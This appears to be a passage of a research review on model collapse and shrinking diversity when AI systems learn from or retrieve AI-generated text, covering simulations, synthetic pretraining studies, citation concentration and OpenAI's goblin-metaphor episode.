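Curation doesn't have to narrow a model's output, though. If half the people choosing prefer rivers and half prefer thieves, equally strongly, their choices cancel out and the share of each stays the same on average. The output narrows when most of them share a preference, such as the taste for typical text that Zhang and colleagues found in preference data.

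Developers can also change how a model learns from the text they keep. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports on a study in npj Artificial Intelligence that reduced the weight of tokens a model already predicts with great confidence, so that more of the training effort went to less predictable text. According to Parker, the share of synthetic data could then be more than 2.3 times as high before the usual signs of collapse appeared, so the method delays the loss but doesn't prevent it.

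### Models that learn from one another

When models train on one another's text, each one can become more varied while the models as a group become more alike. Suppose one company's human data are 90% rivers and 10% thieves, and another's are 30% rivers and 70% thieves. In each generation, the first company's model, A, and the second's, B, both take half of their training text from their own company's human data and half from the two models' pooled output. With no sampling error, A settles at 75% rivers and B at 45%, so each is closer to an even split than its human data, and the gap between them is half as large.

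Each model's output is now more varied, because each has learned the other's preferred metaphor. The difference between them has halved, from 60 points to 30. River metaphors still make up 60% of the pooled output, so someone who samples from both models sees no change in overall diversity. If human data made up only 10% of each model's training text, the difference would shrink to 6 points.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, found this smoothing effect in a more general theory, where any model can learn from any other. A small error in one model can pass through the others and return to it, and they showed that the network is stable if such errors shrink along the way. The maximum safe share of synthetic data therefore depends on the connections between models as well as on each model's training. They tested the theory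 on simple distributions and small images, so it is still uncertain whether it applies to text.

Vu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Llama model on science questions and another on school mathematics, and both on the same collection of books. They then updated both copies 15 times. Depending on the run, none, half or all of the data for each update was text the two models had just written, and the rest was the original human data. The table shows each model's loss on mathematics (lower is better) and the cosine similarity between the two models' outputs on each kind of text.

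| Share of each update written by the models | Science model's loss on mathematics | Mathematics model's loss on mathematics | Similarity, science | Similarity, mathematics | Similarity, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| None | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Half | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| All | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.58 |

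With an equal mix of human and synthetic text, the science model learned a good deal of mathematics from the other model's output, and the mathematics model lost almost nothing. When the models trained only on synthetic text, the mathematics model became much worse at its own subject. Synthetic text from another model can therefore add knowledge, but it doesn't replace the human data.

Vu and colleagues conclude that exchanging text also makes models more alike. The similarity scores for science and mathematics support this, but part of the increase may be harmless, because two models that can both solve a problem will give more similar answers than a pair in which only one can. The books are a better test because both models had them from the start. Similarity on the books rose from 0.50 to 0.59 without exchange, to 0.64 with an equal mix, and to 0.58 with synthetic text alone. Most of the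 convergence on books therefore seems to come from shared human data.

According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can learn entirely from synthetic text without collapsing, as long as errors from an unstable model can't reach it, directly or through other models. For example, a small model that trains only on a larger model's output avoids runaway error if the larger model keeps learning from reliable human data. If the larger model instead belongs to a closed loop of models that train on one another, its growing errors reach the small model too.

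## Can variety shrink without any retraining?

In the chains described so far, each new model learned from an older one's text. Variety can also shrink while a model's weights stay the same, if models or people later read its output. Many assistants now search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If some of those pages repeat an assistant's earlier answers, the assistant may reinforce them. In simulations, this can make answers nearly identical, but nobody has shown it happening on the real web.

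### A model that reads its own answers

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this loop with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. (Both work at Graphite, the marketing agency that counted AI-written articles.) Each simulation begins with a question and the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews cited for it, then repeats three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times, using the pages as sources.
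2. It expands one or more of these answers into an online article, under instructions not to change the answer.
3. The new article replaces a source or joins the pool, and the next round begins.

In the Replace All version, new articles replace every source in each round. In Replace One, a new article replaces one original page per round. The Search version keeps all the original pages, adds one article per round, and gives the model the ten passages that best match the question.

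The definition of collapse depends on the type of question. A question that asks for a list of named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, counts as collapsed when all ten answers name exactly the same ones. For advice questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, GPT-5.2 checked ten of the 45 possible pairs of answers, and the question counted as collapsed if all ten pairs were judged to be paraphrases. This test is slightly lenient because it can miss pairs that differ. If five of the 45 pairs differed, a random sample of ten would miss all five 27% of the time.

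Of 1,528 simulations covering 1,019 questions, 79.6% ended in collapse. Judging from the paper's figures, about 8% had already collapsed in the first round, before the model had read any of its own output. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 Chat, the version that ChatGPT used at the time.

| Simulation | List questions collapsed, first → last round | Advice questions collapsed, first → last round |
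|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

When Druck and Smith added no self-authored articles, the answers did not collapse. The two largest experiments, which account for 844 of the simulations, have a limitation. To save money, the researchers stopped a run once all the sampled pairs had matched for four rounds in a row, so the stopped runs had no chance to become varied again.

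GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different lists when asked "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. One who had appeared in half of the first answers was now in all ten, while another who had appeared often was in none. Nine separate runs ended with different sets of streamers.

That last result looks like drift. In Replace One and Search, only one of the ten answers becomes an article in each round, which is a sample of one. A streamer named in half the answers has an even chance of getting into the article, and the next answers rely heavily on that article. Popular items usually survive, but even those that appeared in every first-round answer dropped out 7% to 10% of the time. Separate runs can preserve different items, but commercial assistants all search the same web. Druck and Smith cite a simulation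 by Wang and colleagues in which different models that shared one database of documents became more alike.

### Why one article has so much influence

A single article written by the model itself was sometimes enough to cause collapse. After one round of Replace One, such an article made up 10% to 20% of the sources, and 22.8% of the list questions had collapsed. After one round of Replace All, when the model had written every source, 28.7% had collapsed.

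At that stage, the model cited its own articles far more often than other pages, with a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for original pages that a detector labelled as AI-generated and 7.4% for human-written ones. To check whether the model's articles were simply better sources, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every source on eight qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. They then compared only those with top marks for relevance, organisation and answering the question directly. The gap narrowed but remained large, at 38.2% against 13.3%. In a regression that included all eight scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to the citation rate, and being AI-generated added nothing.

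Druck and Smith suggest that the model favours its own answers or style. Their control doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the model cites each article because it is a digest of the other sources, written for exactly this question. Each article expands an answer that already combined those sources. A person's summary of the same pages might attract just as many citations, but the study didn't include one. It also didn't test whether a model over-cites articles by a different model. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a filter for AI text would miss an article that a person wrote around a chatbot's list.

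### How realistic is the simulated web?

Search is the most realistic of the three versions because new articles compete with the original pages, but it leaves out most of what happens on the web. Nobody else publishes during the 30 rounds, and every new article answers the same question, so self-authored pages eventually outnumber the originals. A standard OpenAI retrieval tool picks passages by how well they match the question, whereas web search engines also weigh links between sites. Real publishers may also edit a chatbot's answer or add to it.

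Part of the loop already exists. Druck and Smith estimate that 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in January 2026 were wholly or partly AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. They can't tell how many of these pages repeat ChatGPT's own answers. AI text among the sources is not enough to cause collapse, since only about 3% of the list questions had collapsed in the first round, although AI had written about 40% of their original sources. The simulations show what could happen if a model's answers to a question became sources for the same question, but how often this happens is still unknown.

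*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) instead gradually adds synthetic pages to ten Google results for each of 1,000 queries. Because the synthetic pages exist before the simulation starts, the study tests whether they crowd out the original pages, not whether a model's answers feed back into its sources.

### Which papers models cite

Models also narrow what people see when choosing which real sources to cite. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from three companies by having them write short reviews and position pieces about one topic in machine learning. Each of 120 prompts showed the model 30 papers, drawn at random from a set of 120, and let it cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the author names, shuffled the publication years and hid the citation counts, so neither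 search rankings nor reputation could influence the choice.

The 12 most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model. Random choice would have given the top 12 a share of 15.6%, because some papers would be cited more often by chance. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper appeared in about 30 prompts. Citation choices were nearly as similar between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Even the best mixture of models retained 55% of the excess concentration.

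Eight experts chose papers for 53 of the same prompts. Their top papers received 18.9% of the citations, close to the 18.7% expected from random choice on this smaller set, while the models' top papers received 24.5% to 31.9%. The human data are limited because one expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts. The experts' near-random selection could reflect careless choices as well as broad taste, and some papers may be more useful than others in a review. The experiment firmly establishes that the models share a preference, but not that the experts chose better.

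The researchers then ran a separate chain for each of eight models, adding the 120 papers the model generated in each round to the pool. After eleven rounds, human papers made up 8.3% of the pool but received 15.6% of the citations, almost twice their share. In the RAG simulations, by contrast, models preferred articles they had written themselves. The models' preferences among papers did not weaken or strengthen over the rounds. But the papers shown in the prompts were still chosen at random, so being cited never made a paper more likely to appear. A search tool that ranked cited papers higher could add that feedback.

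### Texts that pass from model to model

A text can also change gradually as models rewrite it. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a human-written text to a model, passed the result to a fresh copy of the same model, and continued for 50 steps. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran each combination five times, which produced 100 chains for each model and instruction. The design resembles iterated learning, except that the models did not learn between steps.

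Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, converged fastest, quickly falling to almost zero whatever the starting text. Positivity hardly changed when the models rephrased, but shifted more under the looser instructions. GPT-3.5 shortened texts, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. The difficulty of a text could stay about the same after one rewrite and still change greatly over a whole chain, so testing a single rewrite would miss the effect.

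To measure the pull towards a common value, Perez and colleagues fitted a line to each property:

value after 50 steps = a + s × starting value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain leads towards a fixed value, the attractor:

attractor = a / (1 − s), strength = 1 − s

Suppose a is 400 characters and s is 0.2. A text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 600 after one chain and 520 after a second, approaching an attractor of 500 characters. The attractor's strength is 0.8. Attractors were strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. They were also stronger for toxicity than for positivity, difficulty or length. In a test with one Llama model, a higher temperature strengthened the attractors for the two more constrained instructions, so more random sampling did not help preserve the original text.

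Strength measures how little a chain's final text depends on its starting text, not how similar the final texts are to each other. If every chain ended with a text of random length, s would be zero and the strength would be 1, even though the lengths varied widely. With the Llama models, positivity scores split into two peaks, and a fitted line can place the attractor between them, where few texts end up. The toxicity result is clear evidence of narrowing, but most people would welcome that loss. The experiment did not measure ideas or facts, and its models are now old.

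### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

People can also create a feedback loop. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) argue that phrases and distinctions from AI text can become social norms when people and institutions keep reusing them, whether or not anyone retrains a model. The paper is conceptual and includes no measurements. Its claim goes further than the evidence that people imitate AI wording, because it covers the concepts available to people as well as their vocabulary.

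Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulated a simpler mechanism, in which cheap access to common knowledge discourages people from looking for rare knowledge. The model represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavy tails. In each round, 25 people choose among three options:

- pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve
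- pay less for an AI sample, which comes only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre
- do nothing

Public knowledge is a smoothed curve based on the latest 100 samples. People earn more when their sample moves this curve closer to the truth, and they judge each option by its past rewards, so they have a reason to seek rare knowledge when it becomes scarce. But every AI sample also pulls public knowledge towards the centre, and part of that harm falls on people other than the buyer.

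Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge p and the truth q with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that do not overlap:

H(p, q) = √[½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx]

After nine generations of people, the distance between public knowledge and the truth was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. Peterson reports that public knowledge was 2.3 times further from the truth with the smaller discount and 3.2 times further with the larger one. The second ratio doesn't match the distances, since 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

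The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is a cut-off at 0.75 standard deviations, which on an ordinary bell curve removes about 45% of everything there is to know. When Peterson moved the cut-off to two standard deviations, which removes about 5%, AI had very little effect. The second is that each new generation takes current public knowledge for the whole truth and searches only within that range. In the extreme case where everyone uses AI and each generation treats what it finds as a new bell curve, the spread shrinks to 42% of its original width after one generation and 7% after three. Without generational turnover, the tails are thinner but the loss does not grow.

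People who update their estimates faster can offset much of the discount's effect. The simulation therefore describes conditions under which knowledge could narrow, but Peterson did not estimate any of those conditions from people's behaviour.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use economic theory to reach a related conclusion in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to their community's shared knowledge, so AI advice that replaces this effort can deplete that knowledge. Their theory is more about how much a society knows than how varied its knowledge is.

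### The research behind the "vicious cycle" headlines

On 2 October 2026, the technology site TechRadar reported that a "vicious cycle" could cause global knowledge collapse, in *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026). The University of Copenhagen had publicised the underlying research the week before in *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), the study behind both articles, is the comparison of 27 models with web search mentioned earlier, and it does not test whether such a cycle occurs.

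Wright and colleagues asked each model about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts per topic. They split the answers into about 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of different claims per topic. It averaged 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model, and 3,110 for up to 40 Google results, which makes search 18.7% more varied than GPT-5. The university's press release says GPT-5 was 18.7% *less* varied than Google, but the correct figure is 15.7%. Few people read 40 search results or ask a chatbot the same thing 200 ways, so the gap applies to what a large group of users could encounter rather than what one person sees.

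In the study by Wright and colleagues, newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. On the topics tested, access to search results also raised the effective number of claims by about 657, from an average of 940 without it. The researchers warn that AI-generated pages could erase this benefit if they came to dominate the sources, but they did not test this.

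## Is the loss compounding in the models now being built?

Developers now train models on a good deal of AI-generated text, and answers from different companies' models have become somewhat more alike since 2023. The available evidence doesn't show that training on AI-generated text caused this. Developers have also changed how they post-train models, and some models now reason before answering. Either change could narrow models' answers even if the base models had learned only from human text.

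Some AI text enters training sets by accident, when a crawler collects web pages that AI wrote. Developers also produce synthetic data deliberately, by having a model rewrite web pages, write textbooks or work through problems step by step. They choose the source, the instructions and the share of the mix for synthetic data, but can control the accidental text only by filtering it.

### AI pages in web crawls

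Hugging Face's *FineWeb* provides an early check on accidental data. The 2024 report describes a training dataset of 15 trillion tokens built from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. For each snapshot, the team trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens each and compared their benchmark scores. Models trained on the last few snapshots did well, and the team wondered whether AI text was part of the reason. Without a reliable detector, they counted seven expressions that ChatGPT often used, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was roughly constant until spring 2023 and then rose steeply.

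The team concluded that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help in small training runs, but said this might not hold for much larger ones. The test was not controlled, and even snapshots from before ChatGPT differed widely in quality for reasons the team could not identify, so some other change could have hidden a small harmful effect. The newest snapshot dates from April 2024, and AI's share of web pages has grown a lot since. The benchmarks also didn't measure whether the models' stories or metaphors had become more alike.

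### Text that developers generate on purpose

The most common deliberate method in recent research is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a web page, for example as an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers. Three large studies tested how well this works.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on web text mixed with rephrased pages or synthetic textbooks (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025). Maini, Dorna and colleagues tested BeyondWeb, a rephrasing method from DatologyAI, which sells data curation (*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, 2025). Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared rephrasing methods and used the results to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens (*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, 2026).

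| Study | Model size (parameters) | Synthetic share | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 0.1 to 3 billion | About 30% worked best | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in large runs |
| Maini and colleagues | 1 to 8 billion | 40% | 63.7% average benchmark accuracy, against 56.6% (largest model) |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Mainly 1.2 billion | 50% | Benchmark score of 17.2, against 13.8 (best format) |

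Synthetic text worked best alongside ordinary web text. Kang and colleagues found that rephrased pages alone were no better than web pages alone, and that synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. Niklaus and colleagues tested four synthetic formats (maths problems, FAQs, tables and tutorials), and all four did worse without web text. The drop was small for maths problems but large for tutorials, whose score fell from 14.3 to 12.3.

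The best share of synthetic text depends on what researchers measure. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted many kinds of English text, and found that about 30% worked best. Niklaus and colleagues measured scores on benchmark questions, which peaked at 60% to 80%. Text in the form of questions and answers may prepare a model for benchmark questions without helping it predict ordinary prose. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing good training data with data that resembles the benchmark.

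Kang and colleagues present their results as evidence against a claim they associate with Dohmatob and colleagues, that even 1% synthetic data harms a model. Dohmatob and colleagues' theory assumes that the real data come from the same distribution as the test data. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the "real" data were unfiltered web pages, which differ from the test texts. Suppose half the sentences in the test texts are formal, compared with 40% on the web and 80% in rephrased pages. If one quarter of the training text is rephrased and the rest comes from the web, 50% of its sentences are formal, which matches the test texts better than web text alone. The experiments therefore show that synthetic text can correct some faults of web text, which is compatible with the theory.

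### Did these studies measure variety?

All three teams discuss diversity, but none measured how varied the trained models' answers were. Kang and colleagues counted single words in the training data and found that synthetic text used a slightly narrower range than Common Crawl. Common Crawl's wider range did not make it better training data.

Maini and colleagues argue that varied styles of rephrasing are essential in long training runs. Their evidence is that BeyondWeb's lead over web text kept growing, while datasets with a single style levelled off. They didn't calculate a diversity score for any dataset, and the datasets also differed in other ways. Cosmopedia, one of the single-style datasets, had only about 27 billion tokens. In a run of a trillion tokens with 40% synthetic text, each Cosmopedia text would appear about 15 times, so repetition may explain part of its plateau.

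Niklaus and colleagues came closest to testing the idea. They compared 10,000 rewrites from each of several small models. Alibaba's Qwen 3 began 7,619 of its rewrites with the same word, "Problem:", whereas Hugging Face's SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. SmolLM2's text was the better training data, even though in a smaller sample only 68% of its maths problems had complete solutions, compared with all of Qwen 3's. The researchers conclude that variety matters more than a consistent format. However, SmolLM2 had learned to rewrite text during instruction tuning, which could also explain its advantage. In the wider comparison, rigid formatting correlated only weakly with worse performance (−0.29).

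These studies also cover a single round of training, so they can't show whether a loss grows over generations. Rephrasing differs from the closed chains in earlier experiments because each text starts from an existing page. If a person wrote that page, the topic and most of the facts come from that person, and the model supplies mainly the wording. Wording might therefore narrow before ideas do, but that is a guess until someone samples answers from the trained models.

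Heavy use of synthetic text doesn't always make a model conventional. Microsoft was early to use synthetic textbooks in pretraining its Phi models, and Phi-4 gave the most unusual answers of the 105 models in Parikh's one-word census. Some were wrong, such as *barometer* for a type of weather, but most of those Parikh checked by hand were valid.

### Capabilities have kept rising

Newer models are getting better at difficult tasks, whereas they should be getting worse if training on AI text were causing a general breakdown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable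 Tasks* (2026), that length doubled every four months in METR's original results, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially in the November update.

This progress is weak evidence about variety, because programs are scored only on whether they pass their tests. A model that always writes the same correct program gets full marks. In the experiment with logical expressions, accuracy reached 100% while variety disappeared.

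Progress is weaker where success is harder to check. Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results aren't evidence of shrinking variety either, because progress on research ideas would probably be slower even if models were as varied as people. Developers can easily reward a correct proof during reinforcement learning, but they have no comparable test for a good research idea.

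### Are newer models' answers more alike?

The longest comparison of open-ended answers covers 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Patel and colleagues gave each model the 100 questions from the Artificial Hivemind study and asked it for unusual uses for ten common objects, such as a shoe or a hammer. They sorted the models into nine periods by release date and compared answers only between models from different providers.

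Mean similarity on the object task rose from about 0.50 in the earliest period to just over 0.60 in the latest, while on the 100 questions it rose only from about 0.66 to just under 0.68. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each provider, and similarity rose every time, so the trend doesn't depend on a few unusual models.

The larger increase may partly reflect how the researchers measured similarity. They computed one embedding for each model's whole list of uses. If newer models write longer lists, the lists will share more uses and look more alike, even if each model's individual ideas are as original as before. Patel and colleagues leave a check on answer length to future work. They also drew only one answer per question from each model, so they can't tell whether any model has become more repetitive. They mention shared training data,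 similar training methods and distillation (training one model on another's output) as possible hidden links between providers, but only distillation necessarily involves synthetic data.

Parikh's census includes successive releases from the same model families, and the table shows two scores for each release. The first, surprisal, is low when a model gives the same answers as other models. The second is the number of different answers divided by the number of tries. With eight tries per question, a model that gives the same answer every time would score 12.5%.

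| Releases, in order | Surprisal (bits) | Different answers per try |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 5, 5.6 Sol, 6.1 Sol | 1.63, 1.47, 1.94, 1.24 | 27%, 22%, 23%, 21% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5, 3, 3.6, 3.8 | 1.63, 1.98, 1.13, 1.20 | 24%, 19%, 18%, 20% |
| Grok 4.20, 4.3, 4.5, 4.7 | 1.82, 1.44, 1.17, 1.20 | 23%, 24%, 20%, 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 5, 5.5 | 1.32, 1.00, 1.67, 1.35 | 18%, 15%, 20%, 17% |
| DeepSeek R1, V3-0324, V3.2, V4 Pro | 1.92, 1.61, 3.23, 1.81 | 35%, 26%, 45%, 30% |

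Surprisal tended to fall with each release across 58 models from six providers, with a correlation of −0.27. When Parikh compared small and large models separately, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Parikh sees a decline in four families (GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen) and a reversal in Claude's latest generation. The second score shows no steady fall in most of these families, but many of the models are already near the minimum, so it had little room to fall.

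Older models could look unusual only because most models in the comparison are recent. Parikh checked this by scoring every model against equal numbers from three periods, and the ranking barely changed. Reasoning is a more serious complication. For 25 models that let users switch it off, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off. If newer models are more likely to reason by default, their answers could become more conventional even if they inherited no loss of diversity from earlier models.

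The evidence on grammar and vocabulary is mixed. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs for New York Times articles written by models from 2023 and by a newer group. The newer models used a narrower range of grammatical constructions and word types, while the newspaper's own writing hardly changed. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up 35% to 39% of the older models' text, about a third of the journalists' and 1% to 4% of the newer models'. But the older models were all base models, and the newer ones were all instruction-tuned assistants given a different prompt, so the comparison can't separate the effect of two years of progress from that of post-training.

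By contrast, *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) reports that models from 2026 have notably larger vocabularies than models from 2024. A model's larger vocabulary doesn't show that its answers differ more from one another, and longer answers naturally contain more distinct words.

### ChatGPT's goblins

One case of a model's output feeding back into training is unusually well documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and it rose further with GPT-5.4.

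OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage a playful style favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes the word more common, some of the model's answers become examples for instruction tuning, and those examples make the word even more common. The instruction-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a search for other overused creatures found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

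OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the goblin mentions.

"Reward-driven amplification" is a more accurate name for this than "model collapse". OpenAI did reuse model output as training data, which is an important ingredient of model collapse. But it does not report a loss of variety or accuracy over successive models, and it measured only one habit, not the whole range of metaphors. The cause is also different. A rare word became common because a reward favoured it, which is closer to the selection by taste described earlier than to drift or sharpening.

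The episode could still have reduced variety if goblins replaced many different images. It also shows that developers are likely to catch a word that a model starts overusing. Users complained about odd verbal habits, and OpenAI's staff could search for "goblin". If a model had instead stopped comparing time to a weaver, probably nobody would have noticed.

### Inherited or created afresh?

A new assistant's text can lack variety because the assistant learned from older models' uniform text, or because its own post-training reduced the variety of its base model. Only the first kind of loss can compound. Karouzos and colleagues found that one version of Olmo 3 kept 34% of its base model's variety after post-training. If every developer started from an equally varied base model and lost the same proportion, each new assistant would also have 34%. If each later base model instead learned only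 from the previous assistant's text, the first three assistants would have 34%, 12% and 4% of the original base model's variety. Real training sets contain a lot of human text, so any inherited loss should be much smaller than that.

DeepSeek's models are good evidence that post-training matters. V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, and DeepSeek didn't pretrain V3.2 separately. Yet V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only seven. Synthetic data can't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek trained V3-0324 partly on output from its reasoning model R1, and V3.2 also has synthetic reasoning in its ancestry. The rest of the training recipe must matter too. Sampling also partly explains V3.2's unusual answers, since its lead in surprisal shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55 when Parikh asked for each model's most probable answer.

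There are also hints that models inherit word preferences from other models. When Parikh asked the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 base model to pick a word, it never produced *serendipity* in 199 answers. After instruction tuning, *serendipity* was its most common answer, at 14%. The tuning data included a synthetic tool for picking random words, and *serendipity* was the word it returned most often. One model's most frequent word could plausibly pass to another this way. However, the word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million examples, and later training reduced its share of answers to 2%. Parikh proposes training the same base model with and without the synthetic examples that contain the word, to test whether they caused the change.

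The cause of the goblin references in GPT-5.5's output is ambiguous in the same way. The model may have learned them from examples that older models wrote, or the faulty reward may still have been active during its own training. OpenAI doesn't report a version trained with either possible cause removed.

Comparing base models of different ages is a more general test, because inherited narrowness should show up before post-training. In Parikh's data, the 2024 base model behind Tülu 3 gave the census's most common answer 5% of the time, while three newer base models gave it 15% to 25% of the time. This increase is consistent with inheritance, but the newer models may also just be better at answering, since base models often fail to answer the question at all. When Parikh instead compared the probabilities that base models gave to a short list of candidate answers, each model ranked the most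 common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories. Most of the difference may therefore come from learning to answer questions.

Researchers could test directly whether models inherit the loss by training two base models on text matched for topic and total length but containing different amounts of AI writing, then giving both the same post-training. They would sample many answers to each open-ended question before and after post-training. If the two base models gave equally varied answers and the two assistants gave equally narrow ones, post-training would be creating the narrowness anew in each model. If the base model trained on more AI text already gave less varied answers, it would have inherited some of the loss. To test for compounding, researchers would have to train another base model on each assistant's output and see whether the gap grew.
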